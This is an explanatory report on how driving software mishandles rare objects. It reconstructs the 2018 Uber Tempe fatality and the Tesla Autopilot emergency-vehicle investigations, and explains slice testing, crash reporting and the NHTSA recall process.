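# Driver-assistance and robotaxi failures traced to rare object types

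## How driving software handles objects, and how recalls work

Driving software steers, brakes and accelerates a car for part or all of a trip. Carmakers sell it as a feature of ordinary cars, and companies such as Waymo run it in robotaxis with nobody at the wheel. Most of what the software has to handle is common, such as cars, trucks, pedestrians and traffic lights. Other objects appear far less often, such as a parked fire engine, a chain across a driveway or a kangaroo. Over the past decade, rare objects like these have been central to a number of crashes, defect investigations and recalls. Here, "object type" means a kind of thing on or near the road that the software may need to treat differently from other things.

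Each case raises the questions of which part of the system failed and whether a separate test on that object type before release would have exposed the failure. Answering either question takes some knowledge of how the software processes an object and what US law requires companies to disclose when the software fails.

### Who has to watch the road

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (all driving, everywhere). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, uses the same scale. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which governs crash reporting, a Level 2 driver-assistance system can control steering and speed at the same time, but the human driver must stay "fully and continuously engaged in the driving task." At Level 3, a human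 must take back control on request. A Level 4 system does all the driving in certain circumstances and needs no human ready to take over. NHTSA counts Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving systems. A system's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to work.

When a driver-assistance system misses an object, a person is supposed to notice and brake, so a crash usually means that both the system and the person failed. A robotaxi has no such person. The difference is a little smaller in practice because some Level 2 systems now do nearly all the driving, although the human is still legally the driver. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a product category, often labelled "L2++", in which the car drives the whole route through a city while the human supervises and must be ready to take over instantly.

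### One object, four stages

In the classical design described by Nebot and Berrio Perez, separate modules work in sequence. Sensors collect raw data, and the software places the car on a map. Perception finds and classifies objects and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts their paths over the next several seconds, planning generates a path for the car, and a control layer turns that path into steering and braking. Perception includes detection, which finds an object in one moment's data, and tracking, which follows it from one moment to the next.

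A hypothetical street sweeper creeps along the curb and occasionally backs up a few yards. The detector draws a box around it in every frame but labels it "truck" because the list of labels has no entry for sweepers. Tracking links the boxes over time and correctly estimates the sweeper's position, heading and walking-pace speed. But trucks in the training data nearly always keep going forward, so the prediction stage forecasts that this one will too. The planner moves the car up close behind it, the sweeper reverses, and the two collide.

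The car can also make a mistake when its forecast is correct. Suppose a ladder has fallen off a van. Detection finds it, tracking estimates its speed as zero, and prediction correctly forecasts that it will stay where it is. But the planner has a rule that lets the car drive over low debris, added so that the car would stop braking for paper bags, and the car drives over the ladder.

Part of the trouble is that information is lost between stages. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026), a paper on joining perception and prediction in one model, notes that modular designs often pass along only a few descriptors, such as position, velocity and acceleration. The sweeper's brushes and amber light may be clear in the camera image but missing from what the planner receives. The same paper finds that modular systems do not yet have a practical way to stop errors from spreading and accumulating across stages while running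 in real time. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) adds that a system that ignores these uncertainties can make overconfident decisions.

Planning also has weak points. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) divides it into path planning, behavior planning and motion planning. Path planning in modular systems relies mostly on hand-written rules, which often adapt poorly to the variety of real roads. Behavior planning frequently uses probabilistic models that evaluate an action against several plausible outcomes. This helps only if those outcomes include the one that matters, such as a truck reversing.

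Researchers can measure this kind of failure separately. *MoDitector* (2025), a method for testing driving systems in simulation, counts a planning error when the planned path collides with an object that the earlier stages had detected. It ignores the simulator's record of where everything was, so that objects the planner never received don't count as planning errors. By that measure, the ladder case is a planning error, and tests of the detector alone would have missed it.

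Many companies are now moving from separate stages to end-to-end systems, in which a single neural network, or a set of networks trained together, turns sensor data into driving commands. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla's Full Self-Driving V12, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with one network. They say such systems, when trained on millions of hours of driving, respond sensibly to construction zones and emergency vehicles without being programmed to. But they also say a network trained to copy human drivers can struggle with rare cases because the data contain few examples. Developers therefore add a second phase of training on unusual situations, some recorded by the fleet and some simulated. End-to-end designs do not remove the shortage of examples, and they make it harder to trace a failure to a particular stage. Testing by object type still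 works because it requires only a scene and a result.

### Slices, and what an average hides

A slice is a named part of the test data, such as all scenes with a parked fire engine at night. Slice coverage depends on whether anyone defined the slice and whether it held enough examples to judge the system on it. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026) applies these terms from machine-learning evaluation to driving. Hüger, who works at the automotive software company CARIAD, proposes that developers keep reporting their results but state next to them which slices have too few examples to support a conclusion.

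The reason is arithmetic. Imagine a test set of 100,000 objects, of which 99,900 are common and 100 belong to one rare type. The detector finds 99% of the common objects and 40% of the rare ones:

- common objects found: 99,900 × 0.99 = 98,901
- rare objects found: 100 × 0.40 = 40
- overall: 98,941 of 100,000, or 98.94%

If the detector had found the rare type as reliably as everything else, the overall rate would have been 99%. Missing 60 of 100 rare objects lowers that rate by only 0.06 percentage points, which looks like noise. If the next release finds 99.1% of common objects and none of the rare ones, the overall rate rises to 99.00%, and a team that watches only that number will ship the update as an improvement.

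Scoring a rare object type separately solves this problem only if the test set has enough examples of it. If a detector finds 40 of 100 examples, its true detection rate is probably between about 30% and 50%, which is clearly poor. If it finds 2 of 5, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1% of some object type, a developer needs around 300 examples with no misses, and the examples must be independent, so 300 frames of the same fire engine would not be enough.

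Hüger took 1,000 camera frames of urban driving and defined six slices for pedestrian detection, including night, glare, and people close to vehicles. Of the 200 frames that scored highest for risk, 98.5% contained a missed pedestrian in a risky condition, compared with 34.0% of 200 random frames. The gap is less impressive given that 634 frames in the full pool had a risk score of zero, so they could not count as successes, and that the small detector missed 95.5% of pedestrians even in the random sample. The more telling result is that the pool held only two night frames and three with glare. No way of selecting frames could make up for that, so Hüger left both conditions out of the slice-by-slice results. The study never tagged frames for a seventh slice, pedestrians at crosswalks, because it had no easy and reliable way to do so.

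Hüger's scoring rule can underrate rare objects if engineers confuse plausibility with frequency. The rule weights each slice by the severity of a miss, how plausible the condition is on the roads in question, how hard it is to detect, and how far good average results might lead people to trust the system too much. A chain across a driveway is plausible in any city but uncommon, so an engineer who reads "plausible" as "frequent" will rank it lower. Something similar happened in the study, where glare and motion blur got lower weights because they appeared less often in the 1,000 frames.

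Developers can also look for slices after a test by sorting the errors into groups. Experts used *VISLIX* (2025), a tool built for this, to examine 13 slices of a car detector's results. In one slice, precision was 0.12, so about seven in eight of the reported "cars" were false. The slice with the most missed cars mainly showed streets where cars overlapped in the image. One expert searched for errors caused by buses and grouped them into a slice. This method is useful only for object types that appear in the data, because other types produce no errors to sort.

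### From a crash report to a recall

Outsiders rarely see these test results, but they can see the record of failures on public roads. Much of that record begins with reports required by the Standing General Order, which NHTSA first issued in 2021. The order requires named companies to report certain crashes if the system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. For both Level 2 and automated driving systems, a company has five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to a hospital, sets off an air bag, or involves a strike on a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. For automated driving systems, the 2025 version adds crashes in which a vehicle has to be towed. It also requires monthly reports on less serious crashes, including any in which the vehicle strikes an object and there is property damage, such as a scratched gate. Companies don't have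 to report crashes that minor for Level 2 systems.

This tilts the public record toward robotaxis. Private ownership tilts it further, because individuals own most Level 2 cars and a manufacturer may never hear of a crash unless the owner gets in touch, as NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* acknowledges. Companies do not have to report how many miles their vehicles drive, so nobody can calculate crash rates from these files alone. Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written narrative, which is usually where a reader would learn what the object was, such as a chain.

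NHTSA combines these reports with complaints and other information, and no set number of complaints triggers an investigation. Most investigations begin as a preliminary evaluation, in which NHTSA sends the manufacturer questions and studies the reply. The evaluation can lead to a recall, a closed case, or an upgrade to an engineering analysis, which is a more detailed technical study. NHTSA's *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls* gives target times of eight months for the preliminary evaluation and 18 months for the engineering analysis. In *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, Lambert (2026) reports that the agency opened an investigation in September 2026 into openpilot, a driver-assistance system, after five crashes into stopped vehicles, which are in effect a slice that the regulator put together from crashes that had already happened.

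A recall is a formal notice to NHTSA of a safety defect and its remedy. For driving software, the remedy is often an update that may not require a trip to a garage. According to *NHTSA's Process for Issuing a Recall*, an agency page archived in 2013, a manufacturer can start a recall itself or NHTSA can order one, and either way a public report is required. The law firm Honigman notes in *Part I Navigating NHTSA* that manufacturers began the vast majority of recent recalls with little or no involvement from the agency. If NHTSA later doubts that a remedy worked, it can open an investigation called a recall query, which it aims to finish in eight months.

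The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), another federal agency, is involved in several of these cases, and news reports sometimes confuse it with NHTSA. It investigates individual crashes, determines their probable cause and publishes its findings. It can recommend that a company change its software or that NHTSA write a rule, but it cannot order a recall, impose a fine or make anyone follow its advice. Its investigations are useful to outsiders because they are detailed. NHTSA examines whether a whole population of vehicles has a defect, while the NTSB may spend a year or more on a single crash and reconstruct what the software computed in the seconds before it.

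Under the federal rule, NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2015), a manufacturer must file a recall report within five working days of determining that a defect affects safety. The report must identify the vehicles covered, their number and the estimated share that actually have the defect. It must also describe the defect, the risk and the remedy, and give a chronology of the main events that led to the manufacturer's decision, including warranty claims and field reports.

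A manufacturer must report test results only for a noncompliance, the rule's term for a vehicle's breach of a federal safety standard, and only the results it considered. For a defect, it must instead supply a chronology, which can begin with the first crash. A company does not have to say whether it tested its software on school buses or gates before release, how many examples it used or how the software scored. Some companies may volunteer this, but if a report does not mention such a test, readers cannot conclude that there was none.

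Investigation files are more likely to provide details, because NHTSA publishes its questions and the manufacturer's answers. But the agency first removes confidential business information, and a recall that a company began on its own may have no investigation file. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road. If those become federal safety standards, a robotaxi that violated one would be noncompliant, and its maker would have to hand over the test results it relied on.

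## Uber in Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian pushing a bicycle

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian known to have died in a collision with a self-driving car. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its own prototype driving system. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

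The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report on the crash, treats the system as intended to be Level 4 because Uber was developing it to do all the driving on pre-mapped routes. The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The trip was within the operational design domain, because Uber allowed testing at night and at speeds up to 45 mph. Herzberg was crossing from the car's left, about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk, on a stretch with signs against pedestrian crossing.

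### What the software recorded

The sensors found Herzberg early. Radar picked her up 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and doing 44 mph. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, picked her up 0.4 seconds later. The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other," meaning unknown. It followed Herzberg until the collision but never labelled her a pedestrian. The NTSB reconstructed this sequence from the car's data:

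| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Several switches between vehicle and other | Stationary after each switch, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
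| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Only at 1.2 seconds did the software recognize an emergency. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Fortune (2018), reporting the NTSB's preliminary findings, said the software classified the pedestrian first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, and detected an emergency 1.3 seconds before impact. The NTSB's final report gives a slightly different order and supersedes those details.

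### Why each new label mattered

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, explains how the software used an object's label to predict its path. Each label came with a likely goal. For example, an object labeled "vehicle" or "bicycle" in a traffic lane would normally have the goal of moving along that lane with the traffic. The software combined this goal with the object's tracking history, meaning its previous locations, to generate several possible paths.

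When the label changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history and based its next forecast on the new label. The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

The lane widths suggest that Herzberg walked about 30 feet between the first detection and the impact, or a little over 5 feet per second. By 4.2 seconds before impact, lidar had tracked her for a full second, and she had moved about 5 feet closer to the car's lane. The software then relabelled her as a vehicle and ignored that movement. It ignored her earlier movement again at 2.6 seconds, when it relabelled her as a bicycle. A straight line through her earlier positions would have led into the path of the car.

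Even when the software kept the same classification for the pedestrian, it mispredicted her path. It had 0.3 seconds of usable tracking history at 3.9 seconds before impact, and 0.1 seconds at 2.5 seconds before impact, in which she had moved perhaps half a foot. Both times it predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle or cyclist would. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it again assumed that she was standing still and planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking. Within 0.3 seconds, that maneuver was no longer possible.

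A correct label might not have been enough either. Uber's software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing a road away from a crosswalk. It could still predict such a crossing from a person's observed speed and direction, but only if it kept labelling that person a pedestrian. Someone on foot with a steady label might therefore have been safe. A person pushing a bicycle looks partly like a pedestrian and partly like a cyclist, and so was exposed to both the missing goal and the loss of that prediction when the label changed.

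Label changes also appear in a large dataset that the ride-hailing company Lyft collected in Palo Alto, California. *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports that the most likely label changed at least once for 2.1% of the road users and other objects in the dataset. Most changes were to or from "unknown," but about 14,500 objects switched between two known types, including a pedestrian waiting to cross whom the software mislabeled as a car. Taking a majority vote over the last half second corrected only 1–3% of the cases because the wrong labels usually lasted longer than that. Ivanovic and colleagues instead gave the forecasting stage the probability of every label, so that its forecasts did not depend on a single one. A Cruise robotaxi also tracked and classified a pedestrian only intermittently in the last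 two seconds before hitting her in October 2023, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to include crossing outside a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals.

### The other causes

The safety driver could have prevented the death by braking when the software failed. Streetlights lit the road, and when a police officer later drove the same car toward a stand-in with a bicycle, the stand-in was visible from 637 feet away. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. But the safety driver's phone was streaming a television show, and she was looking down toward it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it.

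Once the software detected the emergency, two of Uber's rules kept it from braking hard. The first imposed a one-second pause, which Uber called action suppression, so that the car would not brake violently for false alarms. Under the second, if the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after the pause, the car would sound an alert and slow gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

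Braking immediately instead of pausing could have softened the collision but not prevented it, because Uber had limited how hard and how quickly the car could brake. It had capped braking at 7 meters per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could manage on that road, and the rate at which braking could build up at 5 meters per second cubed. At that rate, the car needed 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum permitted braking, and it had 1.2 seconds left. To avoid Herzberg, the software had to predict her path sooner, or Uber had to allow harder braking.

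The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. With the factory system on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the results probably overstate the system's performance somewhat.

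About five months before the crash, Uber cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The company had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. Cameras filmed the safety drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the footage, even though their few checks had caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy in less than a year.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers, and failure to guard against the complacency that automation tends to produce as contributing causes, and blamed all three on an inadequate safety culture. Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing were further factors. The NTSB included the labelling problem in its findings, though not in its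 statement of probable cause, as a known kind of limitation that Uber had not managed adequately.

The legal consequences also fell mainly on the driver. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on responsibility for AI systems, reports that Uber settled with Herzberg's family out of court and that prosecutors said in 2019 the company was not criminally liable. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

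### What a test slice would have shown

A set of test scenes showing people pushing bicycles across roads away from crosswalks would very probably have exposed the problem. The fault was in rules that applied every time, so Uber would not have needed the hundreds of examples it takes to measure a rare detector error. A couple of dozen scenes, some of them at night, would probably have included several in which the label changed and the forecast was wrong.

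To expose the fault, a test slice would have had to include pedestrians pushing bicycles across the road. With ordinary jaywalkers, the software might have kept the label "pedestrian" long enough to predict the crossing, and Uber could have passed the test with the fault still present. A slice of cyclists riding with traffic would have been even less useful, because the software's assumption about where they were heading was correct.

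Uber had good reason to test at least for jaywalkers. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. It is unknown how many of those pedestrians were pushing bicycles. The city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists on a 500-foot stretch of the road in one day that June, though a nearby concert probably inflated both numbers.

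A score that measures only whether the software detected an object where Herzberg was would have missed the problem, because the software did so from 5.6 seconds before impact. A score that also checks the label is better, but it depends on how the person who prepared the test data labeled her. The software scores zero if only "pedestrian" is correct, and 41% (2.3 of the 5.6 seconds) if "bicycle" also counts.

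Uber would have known from those bad scores that something was wrong, but improving them would not necessarily have fixed it. Suppose a later version labels the pedestrian correctly in 90% of frames, but the wrong label returns once a second. Under Uber's old rules, it would never have had more than a second of her movement to work with. Some scores don't measure label switching at all. *Lidar-based Tracking of Traffic Participants with Sensor Nodes in Existing Urban Infrastructure* (2025) judged each tracked object by its most frequent label and counted 47 of 48 as correct, although the classifier gave one object several labels in turn as its estimate of the object's size grew.

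*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that standard detection and tracking measures treat all errors equally, regardless of how the car would have to respond. Losing track of a parked car across the street can lower a system's score as much as losing track of a woman walking into the lane.

*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) describes an alternative, which is to compare the plan the software makes from its own detections with the plan it would make if it knew exactly what was there. This would probably have caught the effect of the changing labels. It could still have missed the other half of the problem, the forecasting rules, because both plans rely on them. If those rules do not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, both plans can be wrong in the same way and the comparison will show no difference.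 The same limit applies to the later Cruise and Waymo cases in which the software detected a vehicle correctly but mispredicted its motion.

A more reliable test is whether the car brakes in time. Uber ran a version of this test after the crash by feeding the recorded sensor data into its September 2018 software. In the simulation, the software labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than four seconds before that time. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since Uber ran the test itself, on the one scene that had prompted the software changes. The new version also included several changes, so the test does not show which of them led to the earlier braking.

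Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization, ran a physical version of the test, sending a motorized dummy pushing a bicycle across the path of a standard 2017 XC90 traveling at the speed of the Uber car. With its factory braking system on, the Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. Uber could have run much the same test before the crash, because it already used motorized dummies on a closed course to prepare its safety drivers for jaywalking pedestrians.

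## Tesla Autopilot and parked emergency vehicles

Eight weeks before the Tempe crash, a Tesla in the Los Angeles area drove into the back of a parked fire truck. The crash injured nobody, but it was the first of 11 similar crashes that led NHTSA to open an investigation in August 2021.

The car was running Tesla's Autopilot, which combines two features. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds a set speed and slows for a vehicle ahead, while Autosteer keeps the car in its lane. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road the whole time. Tesla recalled about two million cars during NHTSA's 32-month investigation. The recall changed how Autopilot checks that the driver is paying attention, but did not address how well the software recognizes a fire truck standing in the road.

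### The crashes that NHTSA examined

NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2021), the notice that opened the preliminary evaluation, lists 11 crashes since January 2018 in which a Tesla came upon an emergency scene and hit at least one vehicle there. The crashes injured 17 people and killed one. Most happened after dark, and the warnings at the scenes included flashing lights, flares, cones and an illuminated arrow board. In every case, either Autopilot or cruise control alone was on as the car approached. The agency planned to examine how Autopilot monitored drivers and how the cars detected and responded to objects.

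By June 2022, when NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the list had grown to 16 crashes. The agency had added six and dropped one because the vehicle the Tesla hit was out of traffic with its lights off. Some of the added crashes involved trucks carrying crash attenuators, the large cushions that protect road crews, so the list now covered more than emergency vehicles.

All 16 crashes happened on controlled-access highways. NHTSA's upgrade notice, *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), reported that in crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. At 65 mph, a car covers about 760 feet in that time. The forward collision warning came on in most of the crashes, but only immediately before impact, and automatic emergency braking acted in about half. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before the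 first impact. Disengaging that late does not exempt a crash from the Standing General Order.

Detailed data existed for 11 of the crashes. In all 11, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel before impact, but no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before the crash. Nine of the cars gave no attention alert until the final minute, and four of those gave none at all during that period of Autopilot use. Most of these drivers met Autopilot's monitoring requirements but still did not react to the scene ahead.

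### Culver City, January 2018

The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019) reconstructs the earliest crash almost second by second. At 8:40 on a Monday morning, a fire truck was parked diagonally across the carpool lane of Interstate 405 in Culver City, with a highway patrol car on the left shoulder. Both had their emergency lights on because of an earlier collision on the other side of the freeway. A 2014 Tesla Model S was approaching in the carpool lane behind a large SUV or pickup.

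From seven to four seconds before impact, the Tesla held 21 mph while the gap to the vehicle ahead shrank from 148 to 108 feet. Within the next second, that vehicle moved right to get around the fire truck. With no vehicle to follow, the Tesla's cruise control accelerated toward the 80 mph the driver had set in a 65 mph zone. The system detected a stationary object and issued a collision warning 0.49 seconds before impact. The Tesla hit the truck at 31 mph. Automatic emergency braking did not activate, and the driver neither braked nor steered.

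The car had room to stop when the lane ahead cleared, about three seconds before the crash. It averaged about 26 mph over those three seconds, so it was roughly 115 feet from the truck when the lane cleared. The NTSB's *Factual Report of Investigation* (2019) gives the braking limit of this cruise control as 0.5 g, which stops a car from 21 mph in about 30 feet. If the software had responded to the truck within a second, ordinary cruise-control braking would have prevented the crash. The software did not register an object until the truck was about 22 feet away, and even hard emergency braking from 31 mph takes about 35 feet.

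The car's speed was within the operating range of both the collision warning and the automatic emergency braking. Tesla told the NTSB that emergency braking required the radar and the camera to agree, and that the system could be late in classifying a vehicle with a complex or unusual shape as a threat, or could fail to do so. A fire truck parked at an angle may well have such a shape. But the NTSB had no camera data, so its report does not establish whether the camera, the radar or both failed to identify the truck.

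Emergency braking on this model also stopped once it had cut the car's speed by 25 mph, so a Tesla traveling at 70 mph could still have hit a truck at 45 mph.

The driver told investigators that he saw the vehicle ahead change lanes but never saw the fire truck. He had coffee and a bagel with him, and a witness in another vehicle said he appeared to be looking down at a phone or other device. His phone records rule out calls and texts but not other uses. Unlike the 11 drivers in NHTSA's data, he had his hands off the wheel, and the car had detected no hands on it for the last 3 minutes and 41 seconds. Autopilot gave no alert in that time because it allowed ten minutes without a hand on the wheel at speeds between 8 and 25 mph. By the time the NTSB published its findings, Tesla had cut that to two minutes.

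The NTSB attributed the crash to the driver's inattention, his overreliance on Autopilot, his use of the system against Tesla's guidance, and Autopilot's design, which let him disengage from driving. It discussed the late detection but did not include it in the probable cause.

### Why cruise control discounts stationary objects

Tesla's owner's manual warned that cruise control might not brake for stationary vehicles, especially above 50 mph when the vehicle ahead moves out of the way. Other carmakers' systems have the same weakness, which comes partly from how radar works.

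Radar measures an object's distance and how fast the gap to it is closing. If a car is traveling at 70 mph and the gap closes at 70 mph, the object is stationary, but so are road signs, guardrails, bridges and cars parked on the shoulder. To tell a truck in the lane from a sign beside it, the software needs a precise measurement of the object's direction. Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), an SAE magazine, describes the radar in these systems as having a narrow beam and limited resolution.

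The problem gets worse with speed. At 0.5 g, a car needs about 330 feet to stop from 70 mph, and at that distance a 12-foot lane spans only about two degrees of the radar's view. Cruise control that brakes for every stationary echo near the lane will also brake for signs and bridges, so engineers often program it to discount objects the radar has not tracked in motion. A fire truck that parked before the Tesla arrived is therefore harder to handle than a car that slows to a stop in traffic, which the radar has already tracked moving.

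According to NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), Ford designed its cruise control not to respond to stationary objects when the car approaches them at 62 mph or more, because the sensors might falsely detect such objects at long distances.

Tesla owners have also complained to NHTSA about the opposite error, in which their cars slowed suddenly at higher speeds with no vehicle or obstacle ahead in the lane. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the agency closed its investigation in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers. NHTSA added that the closure did not rule out a defect. If false braking does little harm, carmakers have a weaker case for ignoring stationary objects to avoid it, although drivers may switch off a system that keeps slowing for no reason.

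A vehicle ahead makes detection even harder because it hides whatever is beyond it. If its driver changes lanes at the last moment, which testers call a cut-out, a car following two seconds behind has little more than two seconds to detect the obstacle, determine that it is in the lane, and stop. In 2018, Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing program, included cut-outs in its tests of driver assistance in ten car models, among them the Model S. The NTSB notes that several models performed inadequately in tests with a stationary vehicle.

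The lead vehicle's move out of the lane helps explain the late detection at Culver City. The difficulty of judging distant objects does not, because the Tesla was doing 21 mph and the lane spanned about six degrees at 115 feet. The software quite possibly also had trouble with the truck's shape or angle.

Radar cannot account for all of Tesla's crashes either. The Culver City car had first-generation Autopilot hardware, which used a forward camera, radar and ultrasonic sensors. Tesla introduced a second generation in October 2016 and a third in early 2019, and stopped using radar in North America in 2021. NHTSA later found the same pattern of frontal crashes across all hardware versions. In a fatal crash in Virginia in July 2023, for example, a 2023 Model Y, built after the radar change, hit a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path.

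### From investigation to recall

NHTSA closed its engineering analysis in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. It set aside 489, many because another vehicle was at fault or there was too little data. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the closing notice, sorts the other 467 into three groups. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path; in 145, the car lost grip on a slippery road; and in 111, the driver had accidentally switched off Autosteer. The frontal group includes the emergency-vehicle crashes and all 13 fatal crashes, which killed 14 people.

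For 109 of the frontal crashes, the agency could measure how long an attentive driver would have had the hazard in view. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives these results:

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

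The agency also had data on the driver's response in 135 crashes. In 82% of them the driver braked in the last second or not at all, and in 78% the driver steered that late or not at all.

NHTSA concluded that Tesla had paired a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with one that did much of the driving. It described the result as a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. The agency also criticized the name "Autopilot" and the way the car resisted drivers' steering adjustments and then switched Autosteer off. In the other carmakers' systems that NHTSA tested, lane centering paused while the driver steered and then resumed automatically.

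Tesla filed recall 23V-838 on December 12, 2023, while NHTSA's investigation was still open. The recall covered 2,031,220 cars, and Tesla estimated that all of them had the defect. In its recall report to NHTSA, Tesla defined the defect as controls that "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" of Autosteer. Tesla did not mention any failure to detect objects in that definition. The report's chronology starts when NHTSA opened its investigation in August 2021, more than three years after the Culver City crash, so it doesn't cover what Tesla knew or tested before then.

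The remedy was a software update. According to a description quoted by Teslarati, a news site that covers Tesla, it added checks when drivers used Autosteer off controlled-access highways or approached traffic controls. It also suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 98.8% of the cars had received the update by January 2026.

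On the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened recall query RQ24-009 to examine whether the remedy worked. The agency's opening notice, *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), reports 20 crashes after the update, none with a reported injury. It also notes that part of the remedy required the owner to opt in, and that a driver could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that NHTSA tested the update with the camera obscured and found no difference in when the warnings began. The target was eight months, but the agency does not appear to have published a result by early December 2026, more than 31 months after it opened the query.

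Drivers can apparently still defeat the monitoring. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) describes a September 2026 letter to the US transportation secretary that cited 43 videos, 17 of them from 2026, that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas. A month later the California Highway Patrol released dashcam video of a Tesla hitting one of its cruisers and injuring two people. Viviani's *Tesla driver claims he was asleep on self-driving before hitting CHP cruiser* (2026) reports that the driver said he had been asleep while the car drove itself. Some of these drivers may have been using Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, and the videos do not show how common the problem is.

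### Recognition or attention

One explanation for the original crashes is that the software failed to recognize emergency vehicles parked in the road. This explanation appeared in early press coverage, including Fortune (2021), which described an investigation into a system with "trouble spotting parked emergency vehicles." The other explanation, which NHTSA adopted, is that Autopilot let drivers stop paying attention, so they weren't ready to brake when the software reached its limits.

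There is some evidence of a recognition problem. Tesla said that unusual shapes could delay emergency braking. In October 2021, NHTSA asked Tesla about software updates intended to improve the detection of emergency lights in low light. These updates suggest that the software did not already handle such scenes well.

But cars using driver assistance also hit ordinary vehicles stopped on the highway. In early 2024, Ford Mustang Mach-Es running BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, crashed into a stationary Honda CR-V in San Antonio and two stationary passenger cars in Philadelphia. The crashes killed three people. Both Fords were traveling at more than 70 mph at night, and neither the drivers nor the cars braked. The NTSB (2026) found that overreliance on the system contributed to both crashes and that Ford's driver monitoring did not detect distraction effectively.

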